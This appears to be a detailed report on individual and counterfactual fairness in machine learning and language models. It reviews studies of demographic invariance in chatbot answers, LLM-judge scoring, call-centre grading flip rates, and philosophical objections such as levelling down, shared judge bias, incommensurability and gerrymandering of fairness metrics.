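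Three other language models (Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash) scored each open-ended answer from 0 to 4 on four criteria: whether the core advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same capability, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it avoided unrequested comments on race or gender. Demir and colleagues took the median across the three models and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100.

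Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the general quality of the model's answers but made them more dependent on race and gender. It ended with the lowest scores on all four criteria and the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a test of yes/no decisions such as loan approvals. All four objectives reached a similar general quality with smaller gaps, and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching got the highest scores from the judges. The table gives the score of the worse answer in each of the three prompt pairs that Demir and colleagues print for both methods.

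| Request | Ordinary training | Transformed Reward Expectation Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a grandmother find a Medicare plan | 46.88 | 95.31 |
| The schooling of a typical chef | 60.94 | 92.19 |
| An assignment on political data visualisation | 85.94 | 100.00 |

These are selected examples, so they show the kind of change but not its average size. After ordinary training, the model advised "culturally competent" support for the Black grandmother and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". The excerpt for the white grandmother contains only general remarks about her well-being and finances. After the transformed matching, both answers were about finding and comparing plans.

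### Why matching tokens fails on long answers

Response Matching did well on the forced-choice tests, where the model picks from fixed options, but much worse on open-ended answers. For example, the trained model described the role of a male change management executive in terms of strategy, resistance and risk. It said the female executive's role focused on gender inclusivity, and credited women with better listening skills and stronger empathy. This pair scored only 26.56, although Demir and colleagues report a token-level divergence between the two prompts of 0.00685, out of a maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693).

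A calculation made for this report suggests how such a small divergence can lead to such different answers. It assumes that the reported figure is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence per token, in natural logarithms. This divergence is at most ln 2 times the total variation, so the total variation per token must average at least 0.00685/0.693, or about 0.01. The two prompts would therefore lead to different tokens at least about 1% of the time, even if both answers were generated with the same random draws. A 500-token answer would have about five places where the two versions could differ, compared with one for a yes/no answer, and after the first difference each new token follows a different text. This fits Demir and colleagues' observation that the paired answers begin alike and then drift apart.

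Reward Symmetrization failed in a different way. A man who asked about fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages got a neutral comparison. A woman who asked the same question was also told that fixed rates were the safer choice for women because of women's lower average incomes and career interruptions. Demir and colleagues suggest that such demographic commentary may score well under both prompts, in which case averaging the two scores would not remove it.

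### How strong the evidence is

None of the methods restored the model's original invariance. Even with Reward Expectation Matching, the final gap on DiscrimEval was much larger than the starting model's. But Demir and colleagues describe the starting model as invariant and unhelpful. This makes it the free-text counterpart of a constant predictor, so it is not clear that a useful model should aim to match its invariance.

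Whether ordinary reinforcement learning appears to increase bias also depends on the test. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, the model was less biased after ordinary training than before. Demir and colleagues take this as evidence that forced-choice tests miss failures in open-ended answers. That seems right for BBQ, given the examples they print, but DiscrimEval is also a forced-choice test, and it showed an increase in bias.

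In the main runs, every training prompt named a race or a gender, which may have exaggerated the effect. People seldom mention their race when they ask about mortgages. A second set of runs mixed in prompts that mention no demographic group, and the DiscrimEval gap still grew. It ended at the same level with ordinary training as with the two objectives tested, Reward Symmetrization and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching.

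Another weakness of DiscrimEval as a measure of individual fairness is that its reported gap averages the signed difference between groups over 70 scenarios. If the model favoured women in half the scenarios and men to the same extent in the other half, the gap would be zero.

The most serious problem is with the judges' scores, because each judge was given the answer to only one version of a prompt and had to predict how it would have assessed that answer if the prompt had named the other group. Two answers could therefore both look neutral and still recommend different things. The judges' agreement was also modest. On the starting model's answers to the pairs that should match, all three gave the same score 81% of the time, but the average weighted kappa between two judges was only 0.26, partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. Averaging over many answers reduces random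 errors in the scores, but it can't correct for differences between paired answers that the judges had no way to compare.

### Which prompts should get the same answer

Some requests should get different answers for different groups. Demir and colleagues therefore give each pair of prompts one of three labels.

| Label | Pairs | What a good model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Gives the same content in the same tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
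| Dependent | 379 | Uses the demographic information | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either of these | Advice before a blind date |

A pair is dependent if the group changes what a correct answer contains. This happens when one version of the prompt is factually impossible, when the answer has to list different people, when the group affects a health risk, or when the request concerns a resource that differs between groups.

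The labels act as a rough similarity metric on prompts. An invariant label puts the two versions at distance zero, and an agnostic label leaves the difference between the answers unrestricted, much like the options "the same" and "may treat them differently" that Jung and colleagues gave their students. The dependent label has no counterpart in individual fairness, because the condition of Dwork and colleagues never requires a system to treat two people differently, whereas a chatbot that named the same filmmakers for both requests would be wrong.

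Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this problem, *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as occupations and the law. Some questions require the model to distinguish between two groups, and others require it to treat them equally. Demir and colleagues used 1,819 of the questions, of which 1,121 require a distinction and 698 require equal treatment. A model that always treated the groups equally would answer only the 698 correctly, for an overall score of 38%.

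In the mixed runs, Demir and colleagues applied their matching objectives only to invariant pairs and trained on dependent pairs with the ordinary reward. The judges' scores for dependent answers stayed close to the starting model's, whereas ordinary training lowered them. On this benchmark, however, the model correctly answered fewer of the questions that require a difference after training with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching than after ordinary training. Demir and colleagues suggest that the model learns the boundary between the two kinds of request. The benchmark result is some evidence against this, since the matching penalty on invariant pairs seems to have made the model less willing to distinguish groups elsewhere.

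A language model, GPT Sol 5.6, assigned the labels using a written policy that Demir and colleagues had developed with domain experts. Under this policy, positively framed requests are labeled invariant by default, and a dependent label requires citing the specific content that should differ. Demir and colleagues call these choices contestable. They plan to release the prompt pairs without their scoring rubrics or dataset splits, to avoid presenting their view of which prompts deserve equal answers as the truth.

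The label on the savings question is open to dispute. After Response Matching, the model recommended Black-led financial institutions, financial literacy workshops and loan assistance to the Black user, but none of these to the white user. Demir and colleagues treat the pair as invariant, so all three additions count against the model. Recommending workshops seems to presume that a Black user knows less about money. But a Black user might welcome the names of the institutions, and the policy allows different answers when a resource differs between groups.

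Looking only for harmful stereotypes avoids some of these disputes. Eloundou and colleagues (2025) did this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, using a language model to compare answers. Demir and colleagues object that this applies the same judgement to every task and doesn't specify when a difference is warranted. The objection is fair, but the narrower standard lets an auditor accept many harmless differences without first labelling every prompt.

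### Results that depend on the measure of similarity

Some studies don't use labels and count any large difference between two answers as unfair. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) present one such testing tool, CAFFE, in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o mini turn 1,508 pairs of stereotyped sentences into 72,384 pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. They then sampled 10,858 of the prompt pairs and compared the two answers for each, using several automatic similarity measures with a maximum of 1. A pair failed if its similarity was below 0.9.

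With latent semantic analysis, which represents texts by the words that tend to occur together, 75% of the pairs failed for GPT-4o mini, 89% for Mistral 7B and 93% for Llama 2 7B. With a measure that compares numerical representations from the language model BERT, the failure rate for GPT-4o mini never exceeded 6.32%. Both measures were applied to the same answers, so whether a pair failed depended almost entirely on the measure used.

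Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs. This is a poor criterion, since a measure that failed every pair would meet it even better. They also report no baseline for how often two answers to the same prompt would fail. Some of their prompts also call for different answers. One example asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men in one version and straight men in the other. Mentioning homophobia in the answer about gay men would improve it but increase the measured unfairness. The 75% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-4o mini treats people unfairly.

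Xu and colleagues deal with two of these problems in FiSCo, a method that compares texts claim by claim. A program splits each answer into claims and checks whether the other answer supports each one. The similarity of the two answers is the share of all their claims that are supported. If each answer makes five claims, and the second answer supports four of the first's while the first supports three of the second's, the similarity is 7/10. Rewording a claim doesn't lower this score, but changing a recommendation does.

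The second improvement is to use the similarity among answers from the same group as a baseline. Xu and colleagues collect many answers for each group by varying the name, using several male names and several female ones, for example. They then use Welch's t-test to check whether the average similarity between answers from different groups differs from the average similarity between answers from the same group. If answers for women resemble answers for men as closely as they resemble one another, the method finds no bias, however much the individual answers vary.

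FiSCo still involves choices about which differences matter. It gives every claim the same weight, so a different book recommendation counts as much as a different drug dose, and a change of tone that leaves the claims intact doesn't count at all. The significance test doesn't determine how large a difference is acceptable, since with enough answers even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. FiSCo can also miss a large difference between two particular users if such differences are rare, because it compares groups of answers.

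### Flipped decisions in a call centre

Yes/no answers avoid the problem of comparing texts, but they still vary randomly. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tests 18 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on grading call-centre workers. The models answer questions such as whether the worker greeted the customer, and such grades can affect pay and promotion. The researchers altered 3,000 real transcripts, for instance by changing the worker's name and pronouns, and counted how often a model's answer flipped between two versions of a call.

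The average flip rate, over 13 kinds of change, ranged from 5.41% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 12.95% for Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers ran the original transcripts several times with the same prompt to find out how much of this was random.

| Model | Flip rate after a change | Same-prompt baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% | 4.08 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% | 10.57 points |
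| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% | 1.88 points |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same flip rate, but the baselines suggest different causes. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave consistent answers until the transcript changed, whereas most of DeepSeek-R1's flips could be random. Subtracting the baseline, a rough correction, gives DeepSeek-R1 a lower flip rate than Claude 4 Sonnet, reversing the order of the raw rates. But a grade that changes at random is also unfair to the worker, though in a different way.

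Changing the worker's gender flipped 6.78% of answers on average across the models. A name from another ethnic group flipped 6.02%, and the rate rose to 9.71% when the transcript also contained a cultural cue, such as a word of Spanish. For religion, the rate was 6.25% with names alone and 9.24% with phrases like "Inshallah". Showing a model notes from the worker's earlier coaching, a change unrelated to demographics, had the largest effect, flipping 16.44% of answers.

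Mayilvaghanan and colleagues interpret the effect of the cues as evidence of implicit bias that remains after safety training has dealt with the more obvious kind. They may be right, but adding a phrase changes more of the transcript than replacing a name does. An automatic check rejected 20% of the altered transcripts for ethnicity and religion because their meaning had shifted, although human reviewers later found that 98% of those with linguistic cues had kept their meaning. The same-prompt baseline doesn't measure how many answers would flip after any small edit. A better control for the gender result would be to replace one man's name with another man's, as Xu and colleagues do in their within-group comparisons, and a better control for the cues would be to insert a neutral phrase of the same length.

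The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so gains for some workers can't cancel out losses for others. This suits individual fairness, but the 6.78% for gender doesn't show whether women or men get worse grades. The researchers also told eight of the models to be fair. The flip rate fell for seven of them, by at most 4.23 points, and rose slightly for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

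## Objections to similar treatment that remain without a metric

Some objections to individual fairness would stand even with the right similarity metric, because they concern the principle of treating similar people similarly. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that similar treatment can be uniformly bad, that the people who judge similarity may share biases, that judging similarity requires a prior view of what is fair, and that some values may not fit on a common scale. He concludes that individual fairness can't serve as a definition of fairness and that nobody should rely on it alone. He mainly criticizes methods that use a numerical similarity function, so some of his arguments may not apply to an attribute swap or to people's judgments about pairs.

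### Treating everyone badly alike

Fleisher imagines a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. Similar applicants get the same answer, but those who could have succeeded at the college have good reason to complain. In a second case, the designers of a risk-scoring tool make it individually fair and then raise every defendant's score by the same large amount. The gap between any two defendants' scores is unchanged, so the tool still satisfies individual fairness, although everyone now looks more dangerous for no reason.

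Both systems pass an attribute-swap test if D is the plain difference in probabilities. Judges of pairs can't object either, because the methods only let them compare two people. An auditor in the online models can report only that one person scored too far above another, and the four answers that Jung and colleagues offered their students are all about how two people compare.

One could reply that these people suffer an injustice but not unfairness, as in Morgenbesser's remark about the police. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some scholars use "fairness" only for comparisons between people and "justice" for what a person is due regardless of how others fare. Fleisher rejects this reply. On Rawls's influential view, justice is fairness, and a rejected applicant who called the decision unfair wouldn't seem to be misusing the word. In any case, renaming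 the complaint doesn't help a designer who wants to avoid such systems.

A better reply is that most of these methods also try to predict accurately. If half of all applicants would succeed, rejecting everyone is wrong half the time. But the aim of accuracy protects applicants only when the decision-maker's losses match theirs. If a default costs a lender ten times what a repaid loan earns, the lender profits most by refusing anyone with less than a 91% chance of repaying.

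Accuracy also does little to prevent the inflated risk scores. If the original scores equal the true probabilities, adding 0.1 to all of them raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.01, which is close to the 0.007 that Shah's classifier lost when its tolerances became tighter.

Group standards have the same weakness. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) applies to them the "levelling down" objection from philosophy, that equality may not be worth having if it makes everyone worse off. The objection is most damaging to an audit that consists only of an attribute swap, because it would not detect a system that fails everyone. Hu and Rangwala's near-constant predictors show that selecting models by a fairness score alone can lead to such a system in practice.

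### Biases that judges share

Fleisher's second objection is that people's errors about race and sex often point the same way. Combining many people's judgments removes errors that point in different directions, but not errors that people share. He compares this to the problem economics faced when psychologists found systematic errors of judgment, because economic models had treated people as roughly rational on average.

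Suppose 60% of potential judges wrongly see two equally qualified applicants as different because they undervalue one applicant's background. A random panel of five that decides by majority gets this pair wrong about 68% of the time. With 101 judges, the figure rises to about 98%, because a larger panel represents the population better, including its prejudice.

Fleisher notes that Bechavod and colleagues do not require the auditor's judgments to form a metric, but he says this does not avoid the problem. Their weaker assumptions may even make the problem harder to detect. They define an auditor's task as reporting "perceived violations", and the learner treats each report as correct. A method that fits a single metric to all the answers at least produces weights that someone can inspect.

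Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, reply to Fleisher that adding judges with different backgrounds may solve this, in the hope that they have different biases. This works if it makes the biased judges a minority. In the example, a panel drawn equally from that population and from one where 20% share the prejudice would have about 40% biased members, and a large panel would usually get the pair right. It doesn't work for a prejudice that most people in every available group share.

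Hiding the sensitive attribute from the judges is another partial remedy. Shah left race off the cards that respondents saw, although the heading of the similarity task identified the population the defendants came from. In the survey on acceptable gaps, each respondent judged only pairs of defendants from their own racial group. These choices limit some kinds of bias, but they mean nobody compared a Black defendant with a White one. So the study can't show whether people would treat two such defendants as similar when their records match, which is where racial bias would matter most.

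Fleisher recommends using group standards alongside human judgments, since a bias too small to notice in any one pair may be obvious in the overall rates. This seems right, and it needs no similarity metric. The objection is most serious for methods that learn from judgments of pairs. An attribute swap doesn't require judgments about who is similar to whom, although someone still has to choose the attribute and, in the language-model version, decide which prompts deserve equal answers.

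### Deciding what is relevant

Fleisher's third argument starts with two universities. At the first, a system learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants. The preference predicts success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The second university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to account for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, and its system learns to do the same.

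Both systems are individually fair under some metric. The first system's metric treats race as a relevant difference because race predicts success. The second system's metric puts a white applicant with 1400 close to a Black applicant with 1250. Fleisher thinks the second system is clearly better, but similarity doesn't explain why. One must first decide which uses of race are fair, so individual fairness can't define fairness.

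Philosophers have long made this complaint about the maxim "treat like cases alike". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that both sides of the dispute over COMPAS can invoke the maxim. Critics can demand that people equally likely to reoffend get the same score, and defenders can demand that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't satisfy both.

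A second algorithm might find the relevant features by working out which ones predict the outcome. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that this algorithm would need to be fair too, and checking it for individual fairness would already require a metric. Several models may also predict equally well while relying on different features, and each would then imply a different measure of similarity.

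The best reply is that individual fairness combines moral judgments people have already made and identifies decisions that conflict with them. It was never supposed to supply those judgments. Fleisher accepts this as a defence of its usefulness, but not of the claim that it defines fairness. Sahlgren and Laitinen add that relying on moral judgments is inevitable, and acceptable if people reach them well.

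On this view, the argument does little damage to methods based on judgments of pairs, since their purpose is to collect moral judgments. It does more damage to Hu and Rangwala's claim that their definition requires no assumptions. Choosing to swap sex but not income assumes that sex should make no difference and that income may. One advantage of the swap is that it makes this judgment explicit, so people can dispute it before anyone collects data, whereas a thousand answers about pairs may reflect a judgment that no respondent put into words.

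### Corrective policies

Fleisher separately objects to methods that require outputs to stay the same when a sensitive feature changes. Under these methods, affirmative action can never count as fair, because it deliberately gives weight to race. He directs this objection at work by Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, but it applies equally to Hu and Rangwala's work.

Suppose the second university adds 150 points to a Black applicant's score and admits applicants with probability 0.3 at 1250 points and 0.6 at 1400. The table compares this policy with one that ignores race. The middle column shows the gap in admission probability between a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250, who are similar under Fleisher's metric. The last column shows how much the Black applicant's probability would change if the university recorded the applicant as white.

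| Policy | Gap between the two applicants | Change under the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore race | 0.3 | 0 |
| Add 150 points | 0 | 0.3 |

A panel that shared Fleisher's view of the two applicants would object to the first policy and accept the second, while the attribute swap gives the opposite result. So the two kinds of metric-free method can imply different requirements for fairness, as well as different ways to measure it.

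Ignoring race can also be a mistake when the only aim is accuracy. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* notes that ignoring a protected attribute misdiagnoses cases where the attribute is good evidence of someone's qualifications. If the test understates Black applicants' ability by 150 points, race helps to interpret the score, much as it helped the insurer in the red-car example correct for a taste in cars. A causal comparison could allow that correction. Points added for diversity would be harder to defend this way, because they don't correct a measurement.

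There is still a good case for ignoring the attribute. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) describes a tradition in which equal treatment means blindness or neutrality, with blind review of scientific papers as an example. A model designed to produce equal outcomes may have to favor individuals from one group over individuals from another, which violates equal treatment in this sense. A swap is also useful in practice because it flags both of Fleisher's universities, so each has to explain its use of race. If the rule exempted any use the institution called corrective, the first university could try to claim the exemption.

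Applying the swap to only part of the process may limit the conflict. Finnish law allows an employer to favour someone from an underrepresented group among applicants with "roughly the same qualifications". Sahlgren and Laitinen interpret this as requiring that the employer assess everyone by the same criteria, that the chosen person be good enough for the job in their own right, and that the two candidates be roughly equal. The scoring system could then have to pass the swap, while the final choice between close candidates takes group membership into account. Eva mentions a related argument for separating scores from decisions. On this argument, it can be fair to give members of a disadvantaged group higher risk scores if the group's actual rate of the predicted outcome is higher, but the decisions based on those scores should then favour the group.

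Applying the attribute swap only to the scores works for close decisions but would not permit the 150 points, which change the assessment itself. This conflict therefore seriously limits the attribute swap wherever the law or an institution's aims allow larger corrections. Judgments of pairs can accommodate such corrections, but only if the judges agree with the policy.

### Values without a common scale

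Fleisher's fourth argument is about choices that stay hard after one option improves slightly. He describes Adele, who can't decide between working for a charity and becoming a professor. An extra $20 for taking the professorship doesn't settle the matter, and her indecision seems reasonable. Philosophers call this "insensitivity to sweetening". If the two jobs were exactly equal in her view, the $20 would settle the matter, so her indecision suggests that they were not equal, even though neither was better.

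The same thing can happen in college admissions. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee can't choose between them, and it still can't after Claire retakes the test and raises her score to 1320.

Fleisher turns this into an argument against similarity metrics by adding Alice, an ideal applicant. Write C for Claire with her first score and C+ for Claire with her second. A metric that reflected the committee's judgments would have to satisfy

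d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, C),

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, C+),

d(Alice, C+) < d(Alice, C).

The first two lines hold because the committee judges neither candidate closer to the ideal, so their distances from it, being real numbers, must be equal. The third holds because Claire's application has improved. Together, the three lines imply that d(Alice, C) is less than itself, so no such metric exists. The contradiction doesn't involve the triangle inequality, which is why Fleisher says the argument also applies to distance functions that aren't metrics, including the one that Bechavod and colleagues assume.

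This argument proves less than it seems to, because the contradiction depends on using distance from Alice as a ranking of merit. Fleisher says that making Alice the ideal student only simplifies the exposition, but individual fairness doesn't need such a ranking. It uses distances only to limit how differently a system may treat two people. If Bridget is 0.10 from both versions of Claire, C and C+, and the two versions are 0.01 apart, then admission probabilities of 0.50 for Bridget, 0.50 for C and 0.51 for C+ satisfy the condition without treating any distance as a measure of merit.

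One remaining problem is that nothing seems to determine whether Bridget and Claire should be 0.10 or 0.30 apart. The answer depends on how much charity work counts relative to science prizes, and the committee has no fixed way to weigh them. Any method that fits a numerical distance will still produce a number, which will look more precise than the judgments behind it.

Such cases may be fairly rare. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out, incommensurability is a relation between options, so having several criteria doesn't by itself make options incommensurable. Two applicants who differ only in their test scores are easy to compare, and applicants with different strengths may be too if one is much better overall.

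Sahlgren and Laitinen also describe several ways to understand the hard cases. Some philosophers think that one candidate is always better or the two are exactly equal, and that people can't tell which. Ruth Chang holds that candidates can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Nien-hê Hsieh suggests that some values are "clumpy", so that everyone in the top clump is exactly equal despite small differences in their records. If Hsieh is right, Bridget and both versions of Claire could be at distance zero from one another. But a 20-point difference would then not matter within a clump and could matter a lot at its edge, as with a hard cut-off in credit scores.

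### Do yes/no answers avoid the problem?

The committee can record its judgments without contradiction using the four possible answers in the study by Jung and colleagues. It could say that a fair system must treat Bridget the same as C and the same as C+, and must treat C+ at least as well as C. Nobody has to decide how much volunteering equals a science prize.

The difficulty returns when the system has to turn these answers into probabilities. With no tolerance, all three probabilities must be equal, so Claire's improvement does not raise hers. With a tolerance of 0.02, the system could give C a probability of 0.58, Bridget 0.60 and C+ 0.62. If Claire's score kept rising and the committee kept asking for her to be treated the same as Bridget, her probability would still have to stay between 0.58 and 0.62. The committee could avoid this by letting the system treat Bridget and Claire differently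 without restriction, but then neither would have any protection relative to the other.

That last answer also doesn't distinguish a judge who thinks two applicants are clearly different from one who can't decide how they compare. Similarly, the auditor in Bechavod and colleagues' model might object to a gap of 0.3 between Bridget and Claire, accept a gap of 0.1, and be unsure about gaps in between. The model can't represent this uncertainty, because every gap either exceeds the auditor's limit or doesn't.

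Still, the online method's proofs hold despite Fleisher's argument, because they require only that some function d match the auditor's reports, whether or not d combines the auditor's values correctly. The argument challenges the idea that d measures how similar two people really are.

Judges could also be allowed to say that they can't decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person whose priorities may conflict, such as saving the most lives and saving their own family. In their simulations, forcing such people to choose can distort what a learning system infers about them, and letting them report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. They study questions about which of two outcomes is better in a single case, so the result may not carry over directly to questions about two applicants.

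Flanigan and Si also identify a limit that a third answer wouldn't remove. Some priorities concern a whole decision rule, such as not imposing harm disproportionately on one group. The implications of such a priority for one case depend on what happens in the others, and some of these priorities can't be detected from people's answers. Judging two people together allows a comparison between their cases, but it can't express a concern about how often a bank refuses people with career breaks.

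Incommensurability is therefore a bigger problem for fitted metrics than for raw yes/no answers. It hardly affects the attribute swap, because a person and their altered copy have the same grades, test scores and volunteering record, so no one has to weigh one against another.

### Satisfying the condition while harming a group

Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, asks how far someone can manipulate a system while keeping it individually fair. Individual fairness sets only an upper limit on differences in how people are treated, so it allows any change that leaves every difference the same or smaller. Fleisher's uniform increase in risk scores is one such change, but Räz looks for changes that, unlike Fleisher's, single out a group.

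The simplest is a "local contraction", which gives everyone within a certain range of scores the same score. Suppose an employer scores applicants from 0 to 1. In group A, 40% score between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with 10% in group B. These scores are evenly spread in both groups. Another 30% of each group score above 0.5, with the same distribution. The employer gives everyone in the range a score of 0.4 and lowers every score above it by 0.1. No gap between two people's scores has grown, so the scores remain individually fair.

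Group A's average falls by 0.05 and group B's by 0.035. Räz proves that this kind of contraction always lowers the average of the group overrepresented in the range by at least as much as the other group's, provided equal shares of both groups score above the range. The difference here is only 0.015, but the effect on the two groups can be much more unequal if the employer interviews everyone above a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.45, the change excludes 20% of group A and 5% of group B from within the range, plus equal shares of both groups from just above it.

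Räz's second manipulation, "folding", reverses the order of the scores in a range. If the range is 0.5 to 0.6, someone at 0.6 drops to 0.4, someone at 0.5 stays there, and everyone above 0.6 loses 0.2. Again, no gap between two people's scores grows, but the weaker candidate now scores higher than the stronger one. The resulting difference between the groups' averages is twice as large as with a contraction.

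These changes need not be malicious. Räz notes that contractions can arise when someone normalises scores or sorts people into risk bins. Contractions can harm one group more than another only if the two groups' scores are distributed differently. A check on group averages or approval rates could reveal that harm, so Räz recommends combining individual and group standards.

The attribute swap does not protect against either manipulation. If a person's score is the same whichever sex the record shows, anything calculated from that score will also be the same.

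Having people judge pairs helps somewhat. An auditor who accepted every gap before a contraction has no new reason to complain after it, since no gap has grown. But the method of Jung and colleagues allows one-sided answers, which can reveal folding. If people have said that the stronger candidate must do at least as well as the weaker one, reversing their order violates that constraint once the gap exceeds the tolerance. Räz suggests that a fairness standard may need to preserve people's order as well as limit the gaps between them.

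Eva suggests a different addition, an "inverse" condition that requires a system to treat people at least as differently as they are dissimilar. This would rule out rejecting everyone, and it could rule out contractions. But it would again require numerical distances, and it isn't always desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airports, where it seems fair to screen everyone's bags even though some travellers pose a higher risk.

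### Choosing the features and the metric

Räz's other main result concerns the metric. Suppose each person's record contains something unique, such as a fingerprint, and the metric puts any two different records at distance 1. If D can't exceed 1, every decision rule is individually fair.

The proof is that two different people have different records, so the distance between them is 1, and their treatment cannot differ by more than that. For example, a bank could approve one applicant and refuse another with the same income and repayment history, as long as their records include different application numbers. If the bank removed the number, the two records would be identical and their distance would be zero, so the same decisions would violate the condition. Whether the bank was fair would therefore depend on a column that nobody considers relevant.

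Less extreme metrics have the same problem, because any metric that gives a lot of weight to features that distinguish individuals leaves a lot of room for treating them differently. Yeom and Fredrikson show that every model is fair under some metric, and a bank could create this room in practice just by recording more about its applicants.

Because the right metric is usually unknown, Räz also considers a version that uses outcomes instead. It requires the same distribution of predictions for any two people with the same true probability of an outcome, such as repaying a loan. It doesn't limit how differently a bank treats applicants whose probabilities are 0.8000 and 0.8001. With detailed records, almost no two people have exactly the same probability, so the requirement again rules out very little.

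Fixing the pairs in advance partly blocks the trick with application numbers. Under an attribute swap, a woman's altered record keeps her application number, so the bank must still treat the two versions alike even if it adds that column. But the swap leaves all other comparisons as unrestricted as Räz's extreme metric does. A bank could even use application numbers as a perfect proxy for sex, by keeping a list of the numbers that belong to women and refusing exactly those. Changing the recorded sex on any one application would not change the decision, so the bank would pass with a divergence of zero.

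Human judges can ignore an application number, provided that they see the relevant pair. The bank therefore shouldn't choose the pairs or decide which features the judges see. Drawing pairs at random, as Jung and colleagues did, stops the bank from choosing them, but a flexible enough system could still recognise the judged pairs and treat only those alike. Restricting the system to simple rules or auditing it with new pairs would make this harder. Räz's result about metrics is therefore more damaging to the attribute swap than to judgments of pairs, provided that an independent auditor is involved in the judgments.

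### Using the tests as evidence

Fleisher doesn't want people to abandon these methods. He calls individual fairness one tool among several and thinks clear violations are evidence that something is wrong. His *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* develops this into a general account of fairness criteria, which focuses on group standards but, he says, also covers individual and counterfactual fairness. On this account, meeting a criterion is a reason to believe a system is fair and violating it is a reason to believe it isn't, but further information can overturn either conclusion.

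How strongly a failed attribute swap test indicates unfairness depends on how a fair system would be expected to behave in the circumstances. If a lender has no corrective policy and changing an applicant's recorded race alters its decision, that is strong evidence of unfairness. The same result at the university that adds 150 points is evidence only that the policy is in operation. This removes much of the conflict between the attribute swap and affirmative action, since a failed test becomes a reason to ask for an explanation.

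The account also suggests caution about training a system to pass a fairness test. Fleisher notes that raising the risk scores of all white defendants could equalise false positive rates in COMPAS, but would do nothing for Black defendants. He calls this "news management" because it changes the evidence without changing what made the system unfair. A similar concern applies to a predictor that passes an attribute-swap test by giving everyone the same answer.

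Eva goes further than Fleisher and would replace individual fairness with group criteria. His preferred criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their actual rates of the predicted outcome. Groups have measurable rates, so nobody has to judge how similar two people are. But Eva concedes that his criterion would not detect a swap of scores between a strong and a weak applicant from the same group, because the group's average would stay the same. He replies that error rates would reveal the problem if it affected many people. If it affected only those two applicants, hardly any group statistic would change, but a person who compared their files could report it immediately.
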